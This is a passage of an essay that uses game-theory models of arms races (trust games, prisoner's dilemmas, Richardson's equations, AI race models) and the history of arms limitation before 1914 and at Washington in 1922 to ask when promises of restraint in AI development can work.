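Suppose two rivals must each choose between restraint and racing without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the value one rival puts on each outcome, and the other's values are the same.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both players value mutual restraint most, at 4, ahead of racing alone and winning, at 3. If both race, each gets 2. A player that holds back while the other races gets 0, the outcome both fear most. Let *p* be the probability that the rival shows restraint. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing only if *p* is at least 2/3. A player that thinks its rival is 60% likely to show restraint expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it joins a race it does not want.

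This game is also called the stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, use it as their basic model of the security dilemma. In their version, each player suspects the other may be a "bad" type that races no matter what. With the values in the table, restraint makes sense for a player only if the chance of facing such a rival is at most one-third.

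Peace requires both players' doubt to stay below that limit. Suppose country A sees a 40% chance that country B is the bad type, while B is certain that A is not. A's doubt is above the limit, so A races. B knows about A's doubt, expects A to race, and therefore races too. B would also race if it wrongly believed that A distrusted it.

Much smaller doubts can spread in the same way. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) considers governments that differ in how readily they arm. Suppose a rival is equally likely to be any of a hundred kinds of government, of which five arm regardless. Another ten kinds arm if they see at least a 5% chance that the rival will, so the first five are enough to make them arm too. The chance is now 15%, which may be enough to make more kinds arm, and so on until all hundred do. This requires enough variety among the governments for each increase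 in the chance to make another group arm. If every peaceful government had the values in the table, a 5% doubt would be far below one-third and would not spread.

Baliga and Sjöström show that talks can reduce the chance of an arms race, even though each side wants the other to hold back whatever it plans to do itself. In one equilibrium (a set of choices that no player would change alone), governments that would match their rival's choice announce that they are hawks, because they have the most to gain from knowing what that choice will be. Peaceful governments and the few determined aggressors both present themselves as doves. If aggressors are rare enough, these messages reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost nothing. The remaining danger is an aggressor posing as a dove. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who in 1935 agreed to limit the German fleet to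 35% of the British and did not intend to respect the treaty.

Acting in turn can also help if each side reads the other correctly. A player who moves first knows that racing will provoke the rival to race, so racing is worth only 2. With the values in the table, it will try restraint if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the rival is peaceful. But if a peaceful rival mistakes restraint for racing a quarter of the time, as the British in 1909 mistook a published German programme for a faster secret one, the required confidence goes back up to two-thirds. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's repeated version of the game, two peaceful players eventually convince each other that they are peaceful if each finds out when the other has misread it. Otherwise, one misreading can start a conflict that never ends.

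The trust game's main weakness is that it requires values nobody has measured for a government or an AI company. The game also has no unique solution when trust is high. Racing is still the best reply to a rival who races, so even two trusting players could remain stuck in a race.

### When racing pays whatever the rival does

Tirpitz probably did not have the preferences in the table. He wanted a fleet that would make Britain give way, so he would have preferred arming while Britain held back to mutual restraint. Raising the value of racing alone from 3 to 5 represents this preference. Racing is now worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every *p*, so a player does better by racing even when certain that the rival will hold back. Both race and get 2, although both could have had 4. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, and people who say that nobody can risk slowing down in AI usually have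 something like it in mind.

Several recent papers dispute that description. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous. If the technology gives a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, the paper argues, a race risks war and loss of control, so rational states should prefer joint restraint. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

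The think tank RAND published a model that shows where one game turns into the other. In it, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one-half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

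(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%. Its expected prize then rises from 6 to 8, a gain of 2. If the expected harm from the danger is less than 2, the country accelerates whatever its rival does. If the harm is greater than 2, the game becomes a trust game, in which neither country has a reason to accelerate as long as the other keeps to the baseline.

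But if the rival is already accelerating, the country will suffer the harm anyway, and accelerating too restores its even chance of coming first. Both countries racing is therefore a stable outcome, however terrible the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, the catastrophe harms each player equally whether that player waits or deploys, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision and cannot deter anyone. The two models differ over whether one party's restraint makes the disaster less likely. In RAND's model it does, provided the rival also holds back. If the rival would cause the same disaster anyway, the more pessimistic conclusion holds.

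A LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, expresses the turning point as a probability of doom. Building alone stops being attractive when that probability exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is how bad doom would be. The turning point is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. A commenter objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to abolish ageing might value winning enormously, which would raise the turning point.

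Passing the turning point makes restraint possible but not easy. If winning is worth 1, losing −1 and doom −9, a player facing an 11% chance of doom, just past the turning point, must still be about 90% sure that the rival will hold back before doing the same. At a 20% chance of doom, the player needs to be only 44% sure, but this rises to 71% if losing is worth −5. The post is right that fear of losing never turns a trust game into a prisoner's dilemma, but that fear does raise the trust that restraint requires.

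Abraham and colleagues also model the countries as choosing repeatedly until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain while AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, because a country that cheats could face many rounds of retaliation. That threat weakens as AGI becomes more likely to arrive, so promises of restraint that depend on it are least reliable near AGI's arrival, when they matter most. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that risks that accumulate along the way could create conditions for cooperation.

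These models mostly treat the rivals as equals who see the danger the same way. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one country to lead and assume that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. When the two countries are nearly level and do not consider catastrophe bad enough, both race. When they are far apart, the leader may choose to pause because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard takes the opportunity to race. In that situation, neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma describes both sides, and the leader's pause would be sincere but would not stop the race.

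### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and a Quaker, modelled arms races without asking what anyone expected the rival to do. He treated each nation's armaments as a quantity that rises and falls under steady pressures:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the armaments of the two nations, and the left-hand sides are their rates of growth. The term *ky* is the first nation's response to the second's weapons, and *k* measures the strength of that response. The term *ax* represents how much the expense and fatigue of keeping up its own weapons slow its arming. The constant *g* represents its grievances and ambitions, which push it to arm even against an unarmed neighbour, and is negative for a contented nation. The letters *l*, *b* and *h* are the second nation's equivalents of *k*, *a* and *g*.

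The race settles down if *ab* > *kl*, that is, if the product of the drags exceeds the product of the reactions. If the second nation permanently adds one ship, the first eventually adds *k*/*a* ships in response, and the second then adds another (*k*/*a*)(*l*/*b*). If (*k*/*a*)(*l*/*b*) is below one, each round of additions is smaller than the last and they die out. With drags of 1, reactions of 0.5 and grievances of 10, both nations settle at 20. With reactions of 2, armaments grow without limit.

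An unstable arms race can escalate even if both nations are content, if they begin with enough weapons to alarm each other. According to *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, Richardson suspected that much of what people blame as aggression "is really only defensiveness". Disarmament may not last, because two nations that have no weapons but still have grievances against each other will start to arm again.

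Richardson tested the equations on the military budgets of two alliances, France and Russia against Germany and Austria-Hungary. He assumed that the two alliances had equal reactions and equal drags, which let him add the equations together. He also subtracted a fixed allowance for goodwill, measured by trade. The combined budget should then grow each year in proportion to its excess over some fixed level. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reproduces his figures in millions of pounds, and the last column of the table subtracts the fixed level he found, about £195 million.

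| Year | France | Russia | Germany | Austria-Hungary | Total | Total above 195 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 48.6 | 66.7 | 63.1 | 20.8 | 199.2 | 4.2 |
| 1910 | 50.9 | 68.5 | 62.0 | 23.4 | 204.8 | 9.8 |
| 1911 | 57.1 | 70.7 | 62.5 | 24.6 | 214.9 | 19.9 |
| 1912 | 63.2 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 25.5 | 238.7 | 43.7 |
| 1913 | 74.7 | 92.0 | 95.4 | 26.9 | 289.0 | 94.0 |

The five yearly totals give four increases, of £5.6 million, £10.1 million, £23.8 million and £50.3 million. Richardson plotted each increase against the average of the two totals it separates. The points lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of 0.73 per year, and Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes him as remarking that they were closer to a line "than one might expect". He concluded that goodwill between the alliances would just have offset £195 million of spending, a level they exceeded by about £4 million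 in 1909. The slope means that this excess roughly doubled every year.

This is weak evidence that the alliances were reacting to each other. Richardson chose both the slope and the position of the line to suit the data, and with only four points, that left little room for a poor fit. Neighbouring points also share a yearly total, so they are not independent. Any quantity would also give a straight line if the part above a fixed base grew by a steady percentage. Two governments that ignored each other and followed accelerating plans could have produced the same graph.

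Adding the budgets together also hides who was responding to whom, and the data exclude Britain. Under Richardson's simplification, the gap between the two alliances should approach a constant in ever smaller steps. Instead, France and Russia outspent Germany and Austria-Hungary by £31.4 million in 1909, and the gap widened by a larger amount each year until it reached £51.3 million in 1912. It then shrank to £44.4 million when Germany enlarged its army. German spending hardly moved between 1909 and 1911, while French and Russian spending rose by more than £12 million. This pattern looks more like separate decisions with long delays than a continuous exchange of reactions.

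The result also depends on what nations react to. Richardson tried a version in which each nation responds to the difference between its rival's armaments and its own. That version always settles down, whatever the coefficients. He rejected it because arms races do occur. AI companies that only want to catch up would behave differently from companies alarmed by every advance, and nobody knows which description fits better. Cost may also restrain AI companies less than it restrained nations building battleships, because a better model can earn money.

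### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first well-known formal model of an AI race. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

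Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. A team that gives up a small amount of safety raises its chance of winning by the same amount, and a win is worth *s*, its level of safety. But it also makes its own AI more dangerous, which matters only in the half of cases where it wins. The gain and the loss balance when *s* is one-half, so both teams choose that level. Each still has an even chance of winning, but there is a 50% chance of disaster. If both had kept full safety, each would have had the same chance of winning and there would have been no disaster.

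The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When *µ* is higher, skill matters more and cutting corners helps less, so the danger falls. Enmity raises the danger because a team gives up more safety to stop a rival it hates from winning. Adding teams usually raises it too. In a field of five, a team wins only a fifth of the time, so it seldom suffers from its own carelessness, but a small cut in safety improves its chances as much as it would with fewer teams. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, however, adding teams can reduce the danger by making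 a weak, reckless team less likely to win.

The effect of information is less obvious. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble by cutting safety than one that thinks it is average. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, its rival could win by choosing just under 0.2, and would prefer that poor chance of success to losing. The leader must lower its safety to 0.3 before the rival gives up, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

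Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, show that this result depends on the original model's extreme assumption that the tiniest advantage guarantees victory. When luck also plays a part, a small lead matters less, so teams gain less by cutting corners. Public knowledge of capabilities then often makes the race safer, because teams that learn they are far apart cut fewer corners, and this outweighs the harm done when others learn they are close. The paper also drops the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the losers' systems are dangerous too, the risk rises, because teams that are behind take fewer precautions and every team is tempted to rely on the others' caution.

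Progress in safety research can raise or lower the total risk. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that making a risky technology somewhat safer can lead a state to deploy a version it would otherwise have left alone, which raises the total risk. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce it. This partly supports the strong conclusion that safety roles speed up the race, but only under particular conditions.

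Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result about safety research. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of that knowledge. If the risk of disaster is then low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms keep pace with safety only to protect their profits. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be an equilibrium, as in the trust game. Suppose that racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, that safety advances at half their top speed, and that the risk is constant once their capabilities pass safety knowledge. Both firms then do better by pacing together if that risk is above 5% a year. Faster safety research favours pacing because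 firms give up less growth by keeping pace with it.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams learn how strong everyone is and then choose once, so they use that information only to decide how much risk to take. Firms that can keep adjusting also use it to notice when a rival breaks away. The number of competitors remains a concern in newer work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts them towards speed.

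### When a safety promise changes the outcome

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, a unilateral commitment to restraint does not restrain the rival, because the rival can then get its best outcome by racing. A commitment to hold back only if the rival does too can work, but only if it is binding and each side can check what the other does. The rival then has to choose between mutual restraint, worth 4 to each side, and mutual racing, worth 2. If nobody can enforce the promise, each side does better by breaking it, and both know this.

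In the trust game, a promise can change the rival's best choice from racing to restraint if it raises the rival's confidence above the two-thirds threshold, for example from 60% to 70%. A promise raises confidence only if a determined racer would be less likely to make it. In Richardson's equations, a promise has an effect only if it reduces armaments or eases grievances.

*Racing to the Precipice* gives more support to unilateral promises than its reputation suggests. In the earlier example, two teams know nothing about capabilities and face a 50% chance of disaster. If one team binds itself to full safety and the other believes it, the other's best reply is to raise its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.82, because it no longer has to give up as much safety to win. The chance of disaster falls to about 12%. The team that made the promise now wins only a third of the time, but its wins are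 safe, so it is better off than before. It would do better still by breaking the promise after its rival had raised its safety, so the promise has to be binding.

Choosing among these models for a real race requires measuring how much each side thinks it would gain by racing alone, how confident it is in the other's restraint, how strongly its spending follows the other's, and how quickly it would notice the other cheating. The gain a side expects from racing alone depends on the value of a lead, how much haste improves its chance of getting one, and how dangerous it believes its own haste to be.

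The gain from racing while others hold back matters most, because if it is large enough, a competitor will race even when it is confident that its rivals will not. This gain is also hard to observe while everyone is racing. An executive who warns of catastrophe but continues may fear that rivals will not stop, or may think the gain is worth the risk, and would act the same way in either case. If a company kept accelerating when it had a secure lead, or when it could see that its rivals had stopped, fear of being overtaken could not be the reason.

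## Arms limits and rules of war agreed before 1914

In the game-theory models, a promise of restraint works best when it is binding and each side can check that the other is keeping it. European governments made few such promises before 1914. While the arms race went on, the great powers signed many rules of war, which restrict how a country may use its weapons, but no general limit on the size of their armies or fleets.

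### The Tsar's proposal for a freeze

In August 1898 the Russian government surprised the ambassadors in St Petersburg with a proposal from Tsar Nicholas II for a conference on halting the growth of armaments. Twenty-six states sent delegates to The Hague the following May. Best, in *Peace conferences and the century of total war*, thinks the Tsar's motives were mixed. Nicholas had seen a new book by the railway magnate Ivan Bloch, who argued that modern weapons had made war pointless. But the cost of arms also strained Russia more than its rivals, and Russia wanted to avoid matching the new artillery that Austria-Hungary was buying. According to EBSCO, the Russian finance minister thought a ten-year moratorium could bring the leading military states down to Russia's level.

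The Russian delegates asked for a pause rather than cuts. Their army proposal would have barred states from increasing their peacetime troops at home or their military budgets for five years. Their naval proposal would have had states fix their naval budgets for three years and announce in advance the tonnage they meant to build. Captain Scheine, who presented the naval plan, added that governments could start from a figure above their current spending, and that Russia's would be about 10 per cent above.

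Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, the German military delegate, led the opposition. In a speech reproduced in Wehberg's *The Limitation of Armaments* (1921), he argued that the number of soldiers was only one part of an army's strength, which also depended on length of service, trained reservists, railways and fortresses. A government could therefore keep to the agreed number and still become more dangerous. He also objected that the proposal exempted colonial troops, some of whom were stationed close enough to Europe to join a war there, and that a German law already provided for more soldiers every year until 1902 or 1903. The Spectator reported at the time that he denied that armaments were a burden, pointing to Germany's prosperity.

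His point about measurement was a good one and would have troubled a government that sincerely wanted a freeze. Other governments had their own reasons to refuse. The American secretary of state had welcomed the Tsar's idea in a letter of September 1898, *Mr. Day to Mr. Hitchcock*, but said that the United States could not reduce its forces during its war with Spain and that they were far smaller than Europe's anyway. At The Hague, the British, French and American delegates objected to the naval plan, saying that governments could not commit their parliaments to future budgets.

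Attempts to freeze technology failed too. The Dutch and Russians proposed that armies keep their existing types of rifle for five years. Schwarzhoff asked who would decide when an improved rifle had become a new type, and noted that a government might have to show each new model to its rivals and ask for their consent. Russia was the only great power to vote for the plan. No delegation, not even Russia's, voted to freeze field artillery. The delegates could not agree to let countries with old guns catch up with the best existing ones, so a freeze would have preserved the differences between them.

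In the vote on submarines, Germany, Britain, Italy, Japan and Romania offered to ban them if every other country did. Their offers may have been sincere, but the United States, France, Austria-Hungary and six others voted against a ban, so the five did not have to give up any submarines.

The delegates also did not want anyone to check compliance. A Dutch delegate said it would insult the honour of states to suppose that they might break their word, and Schwarzhoff agreed. Admiral Fisher, who represented the Royal Navy, did mention the difficulty of supervision, but as an argument against limiting naval guns. The conference ended its work on armaments with a resolution that restricting military spending was "extremely desirable".

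### What the Hague conferences agreed instead

History Today's *Hague Rules OK* describes a conference meant to prevent conflict that ended up rewriting the laws of war. The delegates adopted a code for war on land, which covered prisoners, occupied territory and the treatment of civilians. They also set up a Permanent Court of Arbitration, where governments could take their disputes. Germany insisted that using the court be voluntary even in minor matters, and few other governments wanted to be bound either.

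The voluntary procedures were still useful. In October 1904 a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats at the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. The British public was furious. The two governments set up an international commission of inquiry under the 1899 agreement rather than go to war, and Russia paid compensation.

Three declarations dealt with particular weapons. One banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years, because military experts expected better aircraft soon. Another banned bullets that expand in the body, despite objections from the Americans and from the British, who used them in colonial wars. The third concerned gas shells. Best notes that nobody proposed to ban machine guns or shrapnel. He finds that over a century of general weapons bans, the successful ones covered weapons the major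 powers thought they could do without.

A second conference met at The Hague in 1907. By then the yearly military spending of the European powers, the United States and Japan had risen from £251 million to £320 million. Britain and Russia had wanted to discuss limits, but Germany refused. Sir Edward Fry, the chief British delegate, offered to exchange shipbuilding plans each year with any willing naval power. The conference then unanimously adopted his resolution that governments should resume "the serious examination" of arms limits. Britain and Germany again considered exchanging information in 1911, after their quarrel over secret shipbuilding. Both governments approved of the idea in public but never put it into effect.

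### From the gas declaration to Ypres

The signatories of the gas declaration promised not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The declaration applied only in wars between signatories, and lapsed if a non-signatory joined either side (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*). The United States never signed. Its naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, argued that nobody had yet made such a shell, and that gas was no crueller than torpedoing a ship and drowning its crew. Britain joined only in August 1907, according to the British foreign ministry's treaty papers (FCDO, 1907).

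On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened more than 5,000 cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine into the French lines. The French and Algerian soldiers died or fled, leaving a gap several kilometres wide. The German command had treated the attack as an experiment and had too few reserves nearby to exploit the gap.

German officials and jurists argued that they had not broken the declaration, because a cylinder standing in a trench is not a projectile. They also accused the French of using gas first, since French troops had carried tear-gas cartridges in 1914. German gunners had already exploited the words "sole object" in the same way, by firing shells that combined an irritant with shrapnel.

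The argument about cylinders is hard to fault if one reads only the declaration. But the Hague code for land war also banned "poison or poisoned weapons", and a cloud of chlorine seems to fit that description. Defenders of the attack could answer that the ban on poison was an old rule aimed at poisoned wells and blades, and that the delegates would not have needed a separate declaration if the ban had already covered gas. The declaration's evident purpose, though, was to keep soldiers from being suffocated, and that purpose applies however the gas reaches them.

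The loophole probably did not decide whether Germany used gas. Fritz Haber, the chemist who directed the German work, favoured cylinders partly because Germany was short of shells and because guns could not deliver enough gas at once. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded an army in the west, objected because he expected the enemy to copy the weapon and benefit more from it, since the wind in Flanders usually blows towards the German side. The British released chlorine from cylinders at Loos in September 1915. By 1916 both sides were firing gas shells, which even the narrowest reading of the declaration forbade. A more careful text would have removed Germany's excuse, but Germany would still have hoped to break the deadlock with gas, and no state had prepared a penalty for the first user.

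### The Haldane mission

The most serious attempt to limit the naval race came in early 1912, when Germany was about to propose another navy law. Two businessmen, Albert Ballin in Hamburg and Sir Ernest Cassel in London, arranged contact between the British and German governments. According to the International Churchill Society (2015), Cassel brought back from Berlin a friendly letter from Kaiser Wilhelm II and a statement of German naval policy that impressed the British cabinet. Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin in February.

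Haldane's visit to Berlin was poorly timed. The Kaiser announced increases in the army and navy as Haldane arrived. On 9 February, while Haldane was still in Berlin, Churchill gave the Glasgow speech that described the German fleet as a luxury. The Churchill Archives Centre, which holds the text, calls its language very frank.

Britain wanted Germany to drop or at least reduce the new programme. In return it was willing to promise not to attack Germany and to help with German ambitions in Africa. Tirpitz offered to spread three extra battleships over more years, but he would not give up the law. When the Admiralty studied the draft that Haldane brought home, it found a bigger problem than the new ships, because the law would also add about 15,000 men and keep many more existing ships ready for action all year. Building the battleships more slowly would not have reduced the danger of a sudden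 attack.

In return, Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality. Its first proposal would have obliged each country to show "benevolent neutrality" if the other went to war. Britain offered instead to make no unprovoked attack and pursue no aggressive policy. Dominion's *Diplomacy of 1912* (1915), a wartime newspaper account, reports that Germany finally refused to continue talks without a clause promising British neutrality if war were "forced upon Germany". Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, refused because he feared this would damage Britain's relations with other powers.

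Each government offered something it could easily give up. Britain had no plan for an unprovoked attack, so a promise not to make one gave the Germans little. They feared that Britain would join a war on the side of France, which the British formula still allowed. But the German clause did not specify who would judge whether a war had been forced on Germany. In August 1914 the German government told its people that the war had been forced on them, as its troops were invading Belgium. A British government that had accepted the clause would have had to stand aside or argue about its meaning during the crisis.

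Bönker thinks that none of the Anglo-German naval talks had a chance. Successive German chancellors and most of the civilian foreign policy elite wanted an agreement, but Tirpitz could block it. Britain wanted to keep a clear superiority at a lower price. The German parliament passed the new law that spring.

### Churchill's naval holiday

Churchill tried another method that needed no treaty. On 18 March 1912 he told parliament that Britain would keep 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany's existing law provided for, and would build two ships for each one that Germany added. If Germany built less, Britain would too. For example, he said, Germany was due to start three large ships in 1913 and Britain would start five in response, but if Germany took a "holiday" and started none, Britain would also start none.

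The offer was an unusually clear conditional commitment because the condition was public, Germany could meet it alone, and both governments would have seen within months whether the other had laid down a ship. The Kaiser replied privately that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. Churchill repeated the offer in March 1913, and again that October in Manchester, where he proposed that Britain delay four ships and Germany two. He put the savings over three years at £12 million for Britain and £6 million for Germany, according to Maurer (2014).

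The Germans had several objections. A pause would have preserved Britain's lead, which Tirpitz had built the fleet to reduce. Tirpitz also worried that a year without orders could cause unemployment and unrest in the shipyards. The Spectator (1913) notes that the Manchester offer exempted ships that Canada might pay for and anything Britain might need in the Mediterranean. *A Naval Holiday*, a newspaper report on the German reaction, cites naval circles in Berlin who feared that Germany would stand by "with folded arms" while Britain went on building. That objection was fair, because a dreadnought paid for by Canada could still fight in the North Sea.

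Domestic politics also mattered. The Social Democrats, who opposed naval increases, had become the largest party in the German parliament in 1912. Maurer quotes Tirpitz's complaint that the public wish for an understanding with England would "pave the way for Churchill's plans". In February 1914, Tirpitz told a parliamentary committee that he knew of the proposal only from the newspapers and that Germany would refuse a formal one too. Many people in London also disliked the idea. Conservatives called the holiday unworkable, and Eyre Crowe at the Foreign Office thought any negotiation with "so unscrupulous an adversary" would be dangerous.

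The German and British naval ministers, Tirpitz and Churchill, had almost agreed on a ratio of battleships, but they differed on which ships it covered and how long it would last. In February 1913 Tirpitz said that he had no objection to 16 British battleships for every 10 German ones, and a year later he gave the planned totals as 65 and 41, which is nearly the same ratio. But he complained that Britain had built 24 battleships in five years, when replacing old ships in a fleet of 65 required only 15. Churchill had accepted 16 to 10 for dreadnoughts alone, and only while Britain's many older battleships were still useful. He expected to need a higher ratio as they aged.

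Historians disagree about how serious Churchill was. Bönker regards the talk of naval holidays as propaganda, while Maurer describes a persistent attempt to stop the race. In May 1914 Churchill hoped to visit Tirpitz at Kiel to discuss a longer agenda that included limits on the size of ships, a smaller concentration of ships in home waters, and mutual inspection of shipyards to reduce spying. Grey and the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, prevented the visit. Churchill had told them he did not expect agreement, and that a German refusal would help him defend his budget against Liberals who wanted to cut it.

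Churchill could have wanted both the agreement and the political benefit of a German refusal. Because a refusal would have helped him, the offer is weak evidence of restraint. It still had substance, because if Germany had cancelled its ships, he could hardly have asked a Liberal parliament to pay for the British ships planned in response.

### Calmer relations after 1912

Relations between Britain and Germany improved in some ways even though these talks failed. In March 1913 Churchill told parliament that relations were noticeably better, and he praised the calm tone of recent German debates on the navy. Germany was spending more on its army, and diplomats had learned to set the naval question aside. During the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, Grey chaired a conference of the great powers' ambassadors in London that kept the fighting from spreading. In June 1914 Britain and Germany settled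 their dispute over the Baghdad Railway, and British battleships visited Kiel that month.

The powers had also ended two crises over Morocco and one over Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia without a war among themselves. In March 1913 Austria-Hungary and Russia agreed on a small arms limit. According to Wehberg, they reduced each company of soldiers on their Galician frontier from 200 men to 150.

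This record is evidence against the view that the arms race led straight to war. Bönker notes that the naval race did not cause the decision to go to war in 1914, though he thinks the hostility it left made diplomacy harder. Cartwright claims in *The Anglo-German Arms Race* that after the Moroccan crisis of 1911 everyone expected a great war sooner or later, but this is hard to reconcile with how much the governments settled afterwards.

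But the naval calm came mostly from Germany's inability to pay for both a larger army and a fleet that could catch up with Britain's, not from an arms limit. In the spring of 1914 Tirpitz was asking for another 150 to 200 million marks, and the chancellor refused on grounds of cost and diplomacy. Meanwhile the competition in armies was speeding up, so anyone who had followed only the battleships would have wrongly concluded in June 1914 that Europe was becoming safer.

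### Limits that held, from the Great Lakes to Washington

A few pairs of countries agreed to limit their forces and kept to the agreement. In 1817 Britain and the United States signed the Rush–Bagot agreement, which restricted each side to a few small armed vessels on the Great Lakes. Either could withdraw with six months' notice. Wehberg records a complaint that by 1909 the Americans had ten vessels there and Canada one. The Canadian government acknowledged the breach but still considered itself bound, because neither country was planning a war on the lakes.

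Argentina and Chile went further in 1902. While settling a border dispute through British arbitration, they agreed to give up the warships that European yards were building for them. The yards could not deliver those ships without the arbitrator's order. Argentina and Chile also disarmed three existing battleships by removing their coal, ammunition and torpedoes, and promised 18 months' notice before expanding their fleets again. Both kept the agreement for its five-year term. Some jurists dismissed it because it was temporary. Both countries later ordered dreadnoughts, partly because Brazil, which was not a party to the agreement, had done so.

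When Norway separated from Sweden in 1905, the two countries created a neutral zone along their frontier and dismantled forts inside it. Three foreign officers checked the work, although delegates at the 1899 Hague conference had called the idea of such checks an insult.

Limits imposed on one side were less durable. In 1856, after the Crimean War, the victors made Russia accept a cap on its warships in the Black Sea. Russia renounced the cap in 1870, when France was losing a war to Prussia. Unilateral cuts did not bring peace either. France reduced its yearly intake of recruits from 100,000 to 90,000 in March 1870 and was at war with Prussia four months later.

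The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 was the first to limit the main fleets of several great powers. After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan had begun another battleship race, even though Britain was deep in debt, the navy was taking nearly a third of Japan's budget, and Congress did not want to pay for the ships it had approved. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference in November 1921 by offering to scrap thirty American battleships and battlecruisers, fifteen of them still under construction. He then named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped too.

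The treaty fixed the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships and aircraft carriers.

| | Capital ships (tons) | Relative to 5 for the United States | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

The treaty also limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and stopped nearly all new battleship construction for ten years, a much larger version of the naval holiday Churchill had proposed. It did not provide for inspectors, but battleships took years to build in yards that many people could see.

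Japan accepted the lower ratio partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortified bases across much of the western Pacific. Without such bases, their larger fleets would have struggled to fight near Japan. A separate treaty replaced the Anglo-Japanese alliance, which had worried the Americans. American codebreakers were also reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and knew how far Japan would give way.

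The treaty slowed the competition in battleships. But it limited the size of cruisers and not their number, so the navies began competing to build cruisers at the 10,000-ton limit, and some of these ships were heavier than their governments admitted. A further treaty in 1930 extended the limits to cruisers and submarines for the three largest navies. Japanese naval officers had always resented the ratio, and in 1934, as the army and navy gained power in Tokyo, Japan announced that it would withdraw. The limits expired at the end of 1936, after nearly fifteen years.

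### Conditions under which limits held

These cases are few, and the successful agreements usually had several advantages at once, so it is impossible to say how much each advantage contributed. The following conditions separate most of the limits that held from those that failed or never came into force.

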